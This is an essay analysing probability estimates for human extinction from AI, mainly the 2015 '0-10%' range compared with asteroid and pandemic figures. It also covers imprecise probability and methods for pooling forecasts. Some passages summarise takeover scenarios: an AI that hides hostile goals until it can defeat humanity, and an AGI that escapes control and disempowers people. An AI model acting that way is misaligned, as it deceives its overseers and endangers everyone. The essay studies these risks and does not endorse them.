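# Wide probability ranges for extinction from artificial intelligence, and how they compare with estimates for asteroids and pandemics

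## The 0 to 10 percent figure and where it came from

Researchers and forecasters have estimated the chance of human extinction for decades. Their estimates cover natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and human-made ones, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists can use craters and orbits to estimate the risk from asteroids, but for AI they have mostly had to ask people what they think. The answers differ so widely that anyone reporting them is tempted to give a range.

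A well-known range for AI appears in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, which the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm published in February 2015. Dennis Pamlin, who ran the project at the foundation, wrote it with Stuart Armstrong, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They put the chance that an asteroid ends or permanently ruins civilisation in the next 100 years at 0.00013%, about 1 in 770,000. For AI they wrote "0-10%". The top of that range is roughly 77,000 times the asteroid figure and the bottom is below it, so the two entries, taken literally, don't show which danger is larger.

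### The terms

*Extinction* means the death of all humans, though some surveys also count a fall in population below a set number, such as 5,000. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity (forecasters often require more than 10% within five years), but the survivors may be able to rebuild.

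Pamlin and Armstrong used *infinite impact* to mean that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and does not recover. They used *infinite threshold* to mean a disaster big enough to start a chain of events that could lead to an infinite impact. They chose the word "infinite" as a reminder that such a loss is irreversible, and disclaimed any mathematical meaning. Infinite impact is close to existential catastrophe as defined above. Infinite threshold is harder to match with another term because its general definition doesn't specify a death toll, although in the passages on pandemics and ecological collapse Pamlin had in mind disasters that kill, or bring suffering to, two billion people or more.

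A percentage can express either a frequency or a credence. A *frequency* is how often an event happens per year or per trial, and people estimate it by counting. Asteroids 5 km or more across hit the Earth about once every twenty million years, according to the report's executive summary, so the frequency per century is 100 divided by 20,000,000, which is 0.0005% or 1 in 200,000. A *credence* is how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity is reporting a credence, because it has never happened and there are no past cases to count. A credence can be based on frequencies, as most people's credence in a coin landing heads is, but it doesn't have to be, and both are written the same way.

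Counting also requires choosing a *reference class*, the set of similar past cases from which a frequency is taken. For asteroids, the obvious class is past impacts of a given size. For AI, someone has to pick an analogy, and the estimate depends mostly on which one. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used the arrival of newly capable species and estimated what share of other species dies out when one appears. The cases included the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived and the island birds that invasive mammals wiped out. The estimates ranged from 0 to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 6.69%, and their weighted geometric mean, which is more sensitive to small values, was 0.524%. Even within one reference class, the choice of average changes the result by more than a factor of ten.

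A probability of disaster also means little without a time window. If an event has the same chance p every year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Pamlin's example was a yearly chance of 1%, which becomes 63.4% over a century. Conversely, 10% over a century corresponds to about 0.105% a year. This conversion is reasonable for asteroids, which arrive at a fairly steady rate. It is much less so for AI, because the danger depends on what people build and when, so the risk is not expected to be the same in 2016 as in 2090.

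Finally, the numbers span several *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. As odds, 10% is 1 in 10, 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, and 0.0001% is 1 in 1,000,000. The largest of these is five orders of magnitude greater than the smallest.

### How Pamlin and Armstrong assembled the numbers

Pamlin and Armstrong chose their twelve risks by searching the academic literature, reviewing the priorities of organisations in the field and holding two workshops in January 2014, one with risk specialists in Oxford and one with people from finance in London. They excluded risks that people can do nothing about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts. Armstrong wrote the chapter describing the twelve risks, including AI. Pamlin, the project manager, wrote and edited the rest, including the chapter on probabilities, which contains the AI range.

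They collected existing estimates rather than calculating new ones, and described the results as placeholders. A later phase of the project would improve them through structured questioning of experts, simulations and fault trees (diagrams that break a failure down into the smaller failures that would have to come first). Pamlin warned that some numbers might change by orders of magnitude. He also said that the estimates ranged from rigorous calculations for asteroids to guesstimates by interested experts for AI.

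Pamlin argued for printing guesstimates because, when nobody supplies a number, governments and companies tend to plan as though the probability were zero. He thought the lack of numbers might partly explain the lack of interest in these risks. This seems right, and readers would have learned even less about AI from a blank than from the range. But a placeholder looks much like a measurement when both appear in the same column.

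All the figures, listed below, cover 100 years except the one for climate change, which covers 200 because of the long delay between emissions and their effects.

| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Infinite impact as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
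| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | not available | – |
| Global system collapse | not available | not available | – |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | about 1 in 770,000 |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | about 1 in 3,300,000 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0-10% | 0-10% | between zero and 1 in 10 |
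| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Bad global governance | not available | not available | – |

"Unknown consequences" covers dangers nobody has thought of yet and those that look far-fetched individually. "Global system collapse", which the workshop participants added to the list, means a breakdown of the world's economic and political order.

The combined risk of the twelve in the infinite-impact column depends almost entirely on the AI entry, which the authors claimed to know least about. All the other figures there add up to about 0.135%, even including the climate figure, which covers 200 years. Three quarters of that 0.135% is the allowance for unknown dangers. If the true figure for AI is anywhere near 10%, the others hardly affect the total. If it is near zero, the total is around 1 in 740.

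A figure with many decimal places can be poorly supported, too. The endnote for the supervolcano figure of 0.00003% introduces a list of sources, but the list is missing. Pamlin did explain in the text that existing estimates were based on the historical frequency of eruptions and were quite rudimentary because so few eruptions have happened.

### Three ratings for each number

Pamlin knew that the entries weren't alike, and he attached three ratings to each of them, every one on a four-step scale.

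One rating, understanding of the sequence, measured how much of the chain of events from today to infinite impact anyone can describe, from none of it to all parts. At the bottom of the scale, there is only a coherent idea that breaks no law of nature. Pamlin thought this rating mattered for the others because without a sequence there is nothing to calculate, and people can only make educated guesses.

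Another was for data, and it had more to do with whether the information covers the relevant steps than with how much of it there is. Estimating the risk from asteroids takes relatively little data. Estimating the risk from nuclear war takes a good deal, much of which is secret (the targets) or psychological (how the people in charge would behave under stress).

The last rating described what kind of probability estimate already existed. Its levels were no estimates, best guesses by experts, calculations with large uncertainty, and calculations with small uncertainty.

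Asteroids rate well on this scheme, pandemics are mixed, and AI rates poorly throughout. For asteroids, Pamlin called the sequence reasonably well known and the data imperfect but rapidly improving, and he found many estimates with transparent methods. The general course of a pandemic is familiar, but one can begin in an almost unlimited number of ways, and most existing estimates dealt with milder outbreaks than the ones he was asking about.

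The ratings were a good idea, and they contain most of what a reader needs to avoid comparing the AI and asteroid figures naively. But when people copy the percentage into their own lists, they generally leave out the ratings on the three scales.

### The reasons for the AI entry

Pamlin called AI the global risk "where least is known". He wrote that even people who expected AI to be possible did not claim they could describe a working one in detail, let alone trace the steps from the present to a catastrophe. He added that data were hard to get because nobody could simulate even a simple version. That reason applied in 2015, but there are now many working systems to study, though studying them does not by itself reveal the steps to a catastrophe.

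His next reason was that the only probabilities he had found came from a small group, many of whom had a passion for AI. Enthusiasts may know the subject better than outsiders, but people who find a danger gripping may also be the ones who bother to estimate it. Pamlin didn't try to correct for this. Armstrong was blunter about expertise in his own chapter, writing that predictions about AI are very unreliable and more uncertain than stated.

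The remaining reason explains why AI is the only risk with the same figure at both levels. Pamlin treated the outcome as nearly all or nothing because he thought an AI powerful enough to cross the infinite threshold would probably be powerful enough to cause extinction. Armstrong's chapter supports this by arguing that an AI more capable than people, with goals that leave out human survival, would remain part of society until it foresaw a good chance of defeating humans. If it could engineer the collapse of civilisation, it could also hunt down the survivors, which a virus cannot do deliberately.

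The argument is sound for the scenario it describes, but it doesn't cover the others in Armstrong's chapter. He also considered a world where extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, so that many AIs of moderate ability coexist and the main dangers are economic upheaval and AI-enabled warfare. He thought people might contain an attack by AIs of limited intelligence. Those paths could plausibly lead to a disaster at the threshold level from which humanity recovers, which should push the threshold figure somewhat above the other figure, although the difference may not be visible in a range as wide as 0-10%.

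### What endnote 627 contains

The text says only that the range is based on "available assessments". Endnote 627 names two of them.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire that the Future of Humanity Institute circulated in July 2008 among participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Participants gave their best guesses about the chances of disasters before 2100. For superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, the median estimates were 10% for at least one million deaths, 5% for at least one billion, and 5% for human extinction. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, so their estimates may not represent anyone else's.

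The other is a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel, "Probability of unfriendly and friendly AI", which the endnote cites along with its reader comments. Kruel had also interviewed AI researchers about the risk. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Kruel AI Interviews*, most of the respondents seem to have found extinction from human-level AI implausible. They did take the technology seriously, since among the twenty who gave full numerical forecasts, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2035. An author reading this material in 2014 could therefore have found support both for a figure near zero and for one around 5%.

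Neither Pamlin nor Armstrong showed how these sources lead to 0-10%. The midpoint of the range matches the Oxford median for extinction, and the top matches the median for a million deaths. That may be a coincidence, and the range may equally be a rough summary of answers from "practically none" to "one in ten". Either way, the evidence is one conference poll and one blog discussion, although Pamlin had described the report as focusing on peer-reviewed sources.

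The nanotechnology estimate is harder to defend. Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology a 5% chance of causing extinction before 2100, the same as AI. Pamlin and Armstrong cited this poll, among other works, for nanotechnology, but put the probability of infinite impact at 0.01%, which is 500 times lower. They also cited the poll for synthetic biology, and it is the only source for their 0.1% estimate for unknown risks. They may have had good reasons to discount the poll's nanotechnology estimate, but they didn't give them. Their table shows AI far above nanotechnology, even though the one source the two entries share gave both the same probability. At least part of that gap reflects how Pamlin and Armstrong handled their sources.

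### Two problems with the label and the scale

People often quote the range as a probability of extinction, but it is the probability of an infinite impact, which also includes a collapse that some people survive but that is never followed by recovery. The difference may be small for AI, because the authors thought extinction was more likely than lesser disasters. It could be larger for the other risks, because an unrecovered collapse after a nuclear war, for example, is much easier to imagine than the death of every person.

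The zero causes trouble of another kind. Pamlin and Armstrong plotted their probabilities on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal ratios: 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on. Such a chart lets 0.00003% and 5% fit on one page. It has no place for zero, because dividing by ten never gets there, and so a bar from 0 to 10% would have to run off the left-hand edge for ever. The lowest mark on the chart is 0.0000001%. (The authors labelled it one in a hundred million, but that percentage is one in a billion.)

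A probability of exactly zero means that the event cannot happen, and nothing in the 2015 report supports that for AI. Armstrong spent several pages explaining why it could happen. The authors presumably meant "very small", but on this chart that might be 0.1% or 0.00001%, a difference of four orders of magnitude.

### How the range travelled

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together specialists in the relevant fields and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-term questions), and asked them from June to October about dangers from nuclear weapons, biology and AI. The participants received briefing material. According to a web forum comment by someone who read it, the material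 on AI listed seven earlier estimates: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The fifth is the 2015 range, listed without its original ratings or caveat.

Four of the seven numbers are identical, and the reader wondered whether the specialists had stayed close to them. This would be anchoring, the tendency to make guesses close to a number one has already seen. One participant similarly suspected that many forecasters had treated the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 as the most pessimistic answer they could respectably give. Neither comment proves that the briefing changed anyone's answer. The people who drew up the earlier surveys and those who took part in the tournament may already have held similar views.

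The list also deserves less weight because its seven estimates are not independent of one another. The 2015 range rests partly on the 2008 Oxford poll, so if that poll supplied one of the 5% entries, participants saw the same opinions twice. The estimates also came from a small circle of people. Ord and Anders Sandberg both contributed to the 2015 report, Nick Bostrom had made the collaboration with his institute possible, and Armstrong worked there. None of this is improper in a small field, but agreement among colleagues who share an institute and read one another's work is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

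Freitas Groff also used figures from the 2015 report in a reference class of known extinction threats. The class included the foundation's chances of infinite impact, converted to yearly values, alongside estimates for asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons. The heading for the results was the odds of human extinction, so unrecovered collapses were counted as extinctions. The weighted arithmetic mean was 0.00539% for this class and 6.69% for the class of newly capable species. The two means aren't strictly comparable, because some of the inputs are yearly chances and others are not, but they illustrate how much the choice of comparison can change an estimate.

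The overview of the Global Challenges Foundation's more recent *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) lists five risks instead of the earlier twelve: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. It defines a global catastrophic risk as something that can threaten the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents, which is a lower bar than infinite impact. The overview still lists AI and asteroids together, but gives no probability for either.

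## What a range of probabilities can mean

A range such as "0-10%" in a list of risks can mean at least five things. It might be a confidence interval around a frequency, one person's uncertainty about the right probability, a belief that is itself imprecise, the spread of opinion among several people, or a way of saying that nobody knows. Different evidence would narrow each of these, and the midpoint of 5% is informative in some cases and meaningless in others.

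### Five readings of "0-10%"

Statisticians use a *confidence interval* when they have counted something. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true frequency in 95% of the samples someone might draw. Suppose an event fails to occur in 29 independent trials. The highest frequency that would still leave a 5% chance of no occurrences is 1 − 0.05^(1/29), or about 9.8%, so a statistician would report roughly 0-10%. After 299 trials without an occurrence, the top of the range would fall to 1%. The midpoint is a poor estimate here because the observed frequency is zero, whereas in a large sample with plenty of occurrences it is close to the observed frequency. To get 0-10% for AI in this way, someone would have to watch 29 civilisations like ours develop it, each for a century, and see all of them survive. A range for AI therefore can't be a confidence interval of this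 kind, although people used to polls and medical trials may assume it is.

One person may also be unsure which probability is right. This *second-order uncertainty* can be described with a distribution over probabilities. An engineer might think that the risk from AI is 9% if a control problem turns out to be hard and 1% if it turns out to be easy, and give each case an even chance. Evidence about the control problem would narrow the engineer's range. The midpoint of the range, 5%, is the engineer's average estimate only because the two cases are equally likely. If the engineer gave the hard case one chance in ten, the range would still run from 1% to 9%, but the average would be 1.8%.

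Someone with an *imprecise probability* has a belief made up of the whole set of probabilities from 0 to 10%, with no distribution over them. They would not say whether 2% is more likely to be right than 8%. They would narrow the set if they found reason to reject some of its members, such as a record of similar cases. They would not give the midpoint as their estimate, because that would mean claiming knowledge they think they lack.

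The range may instead cover the answers of a group, in which the least worried member puts the probability near zero, the most worried puts it at 10%, and each gives a quite definite estimate. Such a range can only get wider as more people answer, whereas more trials narrow a confidence interval. The range would narrow if the members shared their evidence and some of them changed their minds. Its midpoint depends only on the lowest and highest answers.

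Finally, the author may mean only that nobody knows the probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that judgement can't give a numerical value to the probability of every argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. But "0-10%" is an odd way to say that nobody knows, because people with no idea have no grounds for ruling out 30%. They should write 0-100% or leave the entry blank. If a range isn't based on evidence, its midpoint is meaningless and evidence can't narrow it.

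Someone who treats ignorance as an even chance can still arrive at very different probabilities of disaster. Suppose four layers of protection stand between AI and disaster, all four must fail for disaster to happen, and each has a 50% chance of failing. The probability of disaster is 6.25% if the failures are independent and 50% if the layers always fail together. A person who knows nothing about the layers presumably doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty while discussing a model with such layers. He argues that someone who is indifferent about the layers should arrive at a higher probability of disaster than might first appear, because of how the layers relate to one another.

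Pamlin and Armstrong's range is probably closest to a spread of opinion, since they based it on "available assessments". But Pamlin also called AI the least known of the risks, which suggests that the range reflects ignorance. They didn't say whether they would have accepted 5% as a summary of the range.

### Why the range does not fix an average

Even if the range expresses one person's second-order uncertainty, their average depends on how they spread their belief within it. If they spread it evenly across 0-10%, so that 0-1% gets as much weight as 9-10%, the mean and the median are both 5%.

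For small probabilities, it is often more natural to spread belief evenly across orders of magnitude, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% gets the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The lower bound, a, must then be above zero. If the upper bound is b, the mean is (b − a) / ln(b/a) and the median is √(ab).

| How the person spreads belief | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 10% | 5% | 5% |
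| By order of magnitude, from 1 in a million to 10% | 0.87% | 0.03% |
| By order of magnitude, from 1 in a billion to 10% | 0.54% | 0.001% |
| By order of magnitude, from 1 in a million to 20% | 1.6% | 0.045% |

Lowering the bottom from one in a million to one in a billion divides the median by about 30, but the mean falls by less than half. Doubling the top nearly doubles the mean and raises the median by only about 40%. So the top of the range governs the mean and the bottom governs the median. The stretch from 1% to 10% holds a fifth of the belief in the second row but contributes 90% of the mean. (Strictly, a tenfold change at either end moves the median equally. But the top can't rise above 100%, while the bottom can fall indefinitely.)

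The median depends heavily on the bottom of the range, which is a problem for "0-10%" because nobody has thought about its bottom end. Two people could agree on the range and on spreading their belief evenly across orders of magnitude, yet have medians that differ by a factor of thirty because one read "0" as a millionth and the other as a billionth. Their means would still be fairly close, so for anyone who cares about the mean, whether 10% is too high or too low is the more useful thing to argue about.

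Choosing the "neutral" spread doesn't settle the matter, because there are several. Jake Chandler, a philosopher whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), pointed out that an even spread over a quantity is an uneven spread over its reciprocal, though both describe essentially the same thing. A probability can be expressed as "1 in N". If someone spreads belief evenly over N, from 10 to 1,000,000, the median is about 1 in 500,000 (0.0002%) and the mean is about 0.0012%. That is more than 4,000 times lower than the 5% that comes from spreading belief evenly over the percentages, with practically the same range. (The rule about the top governing the mean fails here too, since nearly all the weight is on tiny probabilities.)

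### The case for a single number

The value of a single bet depends only on the weighted mean of the probabilities the buyer considers possible. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a certain event happens. One buyer is sure that the probability is 5%. Another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The second buyer's chance of collecting is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%, so the ticket is worth $5 to both of them. In general, someone who gives weight wᵢ to the hypothesis that the probability is pᵢ has an overall probability of Σwᵢpᵢ.

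*Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) states this as a principle: a first-order probability must equal the expected value of the second-order one. Anyone who violated it would have two prices for the same ticket. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) argues that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to the analysis of uncertainty, because the model that supplies a probability already contains the information about its accuracy. The engineer's model, for example, has one branch for a hard control problem and another for an easy one, and these already show how far the estimate would move if somebody found out which was true.

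Wariness about betting may also explain why people feel more comfortable with a range. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on a proposition at odds implying 1%, and against it at odds implying 10%, but would refuse both sides of a bet at any odds in between. They might refuse because a stranger's willingness to bet is evidence that the stranger knows something. A person can be wary of this and still have a single probability of, say, 5.5% when nobody is offering them a bet.

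This is a good argument for using one number when someone already has a distribution, but it doesn't explain where the distribution comes from. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) questions why someone who is uncertain about a distribution should be certain about its probability. If they aren't certain, they need a third level of probabilities, then a fourth. Either the sequence stops at an exact distribution that somebody has to justify, or it stops without one and the expected values are ranges again. The problem is serious for AI because the choice between the first two rows of the table above changes the mean by a factor of nearly six, and it is hard to see what evidence could favor one over the other.

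### The case for a set of probabilities

Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, three of the best-known writers on imprecise probability, thought that people may sometimes do better to keep a range than to settle on one number. They represent a person's belief as a set of probability functions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a committee. Each member assigns an exact probability to every claim and updates separately by the ordinary rules when new evidence arrives.

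Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with known chances (30 in 90 and 60 in 90), but no single set of probabilities can produce both preferences. Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for red, blue and yellow. Preferring red to blue requires r > b. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r.

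These choices are consistent with a committee whose members all give red a probability of 1/3 but give blue probabilities ranging from 0 to 2/3. A person who dislikes that spread will avoid betting on blue alone. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggested instead that people are applying a habit that serves them well in real life, where someone who offers a bet may have rigged the odds. Some experiments also found the pattern to be less common than textbooks imply. The example shows that sets of probabilities can describe how some people choose, but it doesn't show that they choose well.

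Joyce's argument concerns evidence, and it seems stronger. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another has never been tossed and could be biased to any degree. A person with exact probabilities might give heads 50% for both coins, despite knowing far more about the first. A person who uses sets of probabilities would give 50% for the first coin and 0-100% for the second. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference appears when the person learns something. Someone who starts out treating all possible biases as equally likely should move from 50% to 67% after seeing the untried coin land heads once, but only to about 50.5% after seeing one more head from the familiar coin. This is a decent reply, because how easily the estimate moves reflects how much the person knows. But it gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin, as many people want to.

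A set of probabilities can also arise from exact judgements when nobody knows how two events are related. If X has probability p and Y has probability q, the probability that both happen lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). Suppose a disaster requires one step with a probability of 10% and another with a probability of 50%. The probability of the disaster is then between 0 and 10%. It is 5% if the steps are independent, 10% if the second step always happens when the first does, and 0 if the two steps can't both happen. Someone who reports 5% has assumed independence, perhaps without noticing. The range 0-10% is exactly what the person's information supports, and this may be the most respectable way to arrive at such a range.

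A person with a range of probabilities can also suspend judgement. With a single probability, at least one side of every bet is acceptable, because if one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one. With a range, a person can decline both sides. Whether they can then act sensibly over a series of choices is a separate dispute.

### Dilation and failure to learn

The best-known objection to sets is *dilation*, in which learning something makes a belief less precise. The philosopher Roger White illustrated it with a coin example. He takes a proposition X that an onlooker knows nothing about. He writes whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the false one on the tails side. He has painted over the coin so that the onlooker can't tell which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with X showing.

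The onlooker began with a probability of exactly 50% for heads. X shows if the coin landed heads and X is true, or if it landed tails and X is false. These cases have probabilities of ½P(X) and ½(1 − P(X)), which add up to ½. The probability of heads, given that X is showing, is therefore ½P(X) divided by ½, or P(X). If the onlooker's probability for X ranged from 0 to 100%, their probability for heads now does too. If not-X had come up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − P(X), which also ranges from 0 to 100%. The onlooker therefore knows before looking that either result will replace an exact 50% with a range of 0 to 100%.

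This is strange, but each committee member reasons correctly. If X is showing, a member who is confident that X is true should treat that as a sign of heads, and one who is confident that X is false should treat it as a sign of tails. The side showing is irrelevant only to a member who gives X exactly 50%. The effect is milder for narrower ranges. If the onlooker's range for X is 0-10%, their range for heads becomes 0-10% or 90-100%, depending on which side shows. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion occur in a substantially broader class of theories, so abandoning sets of probabilities wouldn't necessarily avoid them.

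The more serious problem with "0-10%" is that a committee member at zero cannot learn from evidence. Suppose researchers find evidence that is ten times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't, and every member accepts this. A member who starts at probability p moves to 10p / (1 + 9p), so the member at 10% moves to 53%, while the member at zero stays at zero. The committee's range widens from 0-10% to 0-53%.

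More evidence of the same strength makes it worse, as the table shows for three members of a committee.

| Pieces of evidence | Member starting at 0 | Member starting at 1 in a million | Member starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0001% | 10% |
| One | 0 | 0.001% | 53% |
| Three | 0 | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| Six | 0 | 50% | 99.999% |

After six discoveries that each point strongly towards danger, someone whose set of probabilities includes zero has a range of practically 0-100%. Reassuring evidence narrows the range, and if it is ten times likelier when there is no danger, the top falls from 10% to 1.1%. A set that includes zero can therefore narrow towards safety but never towards danger, and I doubt that anyone who writes "0-10%" intends this.

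Walley accepted that someone who starts with a completely open range will end with one, and saw this as a trivial result of a trivial starting point. He thought nearly open ranges could still lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard argued that the completely open range is never a legitimate state of belief. In the table, replacing zero with one in a million lets the bottom of the range move, but it takes six strong discoveries to reach 50%. But Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, treats the problem as general, and *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma. Sets of probabilities were attractive mainly because they went no further than the evidence, and the evidence doesn't determine whether the bottom should be a millionth or a billionth. Seamus Bradley still thinks some versions of imprecise probability do better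 than ordinary probability theory on coherence, learning and insensitivity to how someone presents a problem.

An author who wants to treat the 2015 range as a set of probabilities should replace the zero with a small positive number and defend that number.

### Combining several people's estimates

If the range is a spread of opinion, a reader who wants one number has to pool the answers. Three methods are common. The *arithmetic mean* adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The *median* is the middle answer. The *geometric mean of odds* converts each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people, and converts the result back to a probability. (This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.)

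If five people on a panel put the chance of a disaster at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%, a careless editor would report the range as "0-10%", rounding the lowest estimate down to zero.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.2% | 1% | 0.23% |
| Lowest answer falls to 1 in a billion | 3.2% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Highest answer rises to 50% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.35% |

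All three results for the original panel are below the midpoint of 5%, and the largest is 14 times the smallest. The highest estimate dominates the arithmetic mean. The lowest has a great deal of influence on the geometric mean, which is zero if anyone answers exactly zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. If one of the experts is right and you can't tell which, your probability should be the average of theirs, for the same reason that uncertainty about a probability reduces to its mean. Taking the geometric mean of odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every event about 32.5%, for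 a total of about 97%. Rescaling each probability to 33.3% fixes the total, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

The arithmetic mean has its own faults. Two people may agree that events X and Y are independent, with one giving each event a probability of 1/3 and the other giving each 2/3. Their probabilities that both events happen are then 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, or about 28%. But the average probability of each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 25%. The averages therefore imply a connection between X and Y that neither person believes in.

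The best way to combine people's probabilities depends on why they disagree. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who start with the same even spread of belief about a coin's bias. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in 100 different tosses. Their combined evidence supports a bias around 50%, but the arithmetic average of their distributions has two humps, one around 30% and one around 70%. Geometric pooling gives a single hump at 50%, which is the right place, but it counts only half of the evidence, as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. If they pool only their probabilities for the next toss, the arithmetic mean gives the right answer. Pettigrew and Weisberg also note that when people can describe their evidence, asking for it may be easier than pooling their opinions.

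Sometimes no average of experts' probabilities is right, because the correct combined figure depends on where the experts began. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, gather independent evidence, and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one, so their combined evidence favours it by nine to one, and the combined probability is 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%.

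A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* offered a counterexample to its advice. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket well worth buying. Another reader reversed the example by asking for the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people calculate that the sequence is very unlikely to occur, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers are the same, but this time the outlier is right. Another commenter reported that on Metaculus, a forecasting site, the median and the average of log odds consistently beat the average of probabilities on yes-or-no questions. But those questions have known answers, and it is unclear how far the result applies to extinction.

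The arithmetic mean seems the best default for estimating the expected loss from a disaster when panel members hold different theories, any of which could be right. It is a poor choice when one member is plainly confused. The median is better for reporting what a typical member thinks, but nobody should present it as the expected risk.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Bates, is a real case in which these choices changed the answer by a factor of ten. Bates, who has a background in health economics, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The essay is about the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would escape human control and cause a catastrophe if someone built it.

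Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey split the path to catastrophe into six steps, following a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Respondents gave the probability of each step, assuming the previous ones had happened. The averages were 97.2% for strong incentives to build AGI, 72.8% for safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones, 62.5% for nobody deliberately ordering a catastrophe, 85.1% for the AI gaining access to something that lets it do great damage, 57.0% for this growing into humanity's permanent disempowerment, and 87.2% for that being an existential catastrophe. The product of these averages is 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall probability, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

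Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study the apparent absence of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The results spread across several orders of magnitude. Just over half were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of all these results.

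The spread leans towards low values because one low probability is enough to make the product of the six steps small, whereas the product is high only if all six probabilities are high. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that figure.

The essay's readers objected first to the choice of average. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results is about 9.7%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. One commenter noted that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, which is more than the headline figure. Another commenter described a bet with either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, each equally likely. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so you should accept the bet if you would gain $80 by winning and lose $20 by losing. The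 geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, at which you would refuse. This objection seems correct if the probabilities are meant as betting odds, which is how the Future Fund had defined them. Bates replied that both averages were defensible, but that the distribution mattered more than either.

A commenter also observed that random mixing can't by itself lower the arithmetic mean. When the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Multiplying the mean answers for the six steps gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's result. So uncertainty about the steps makes low-risk worlds more common but doesn't reduce the expected risk.

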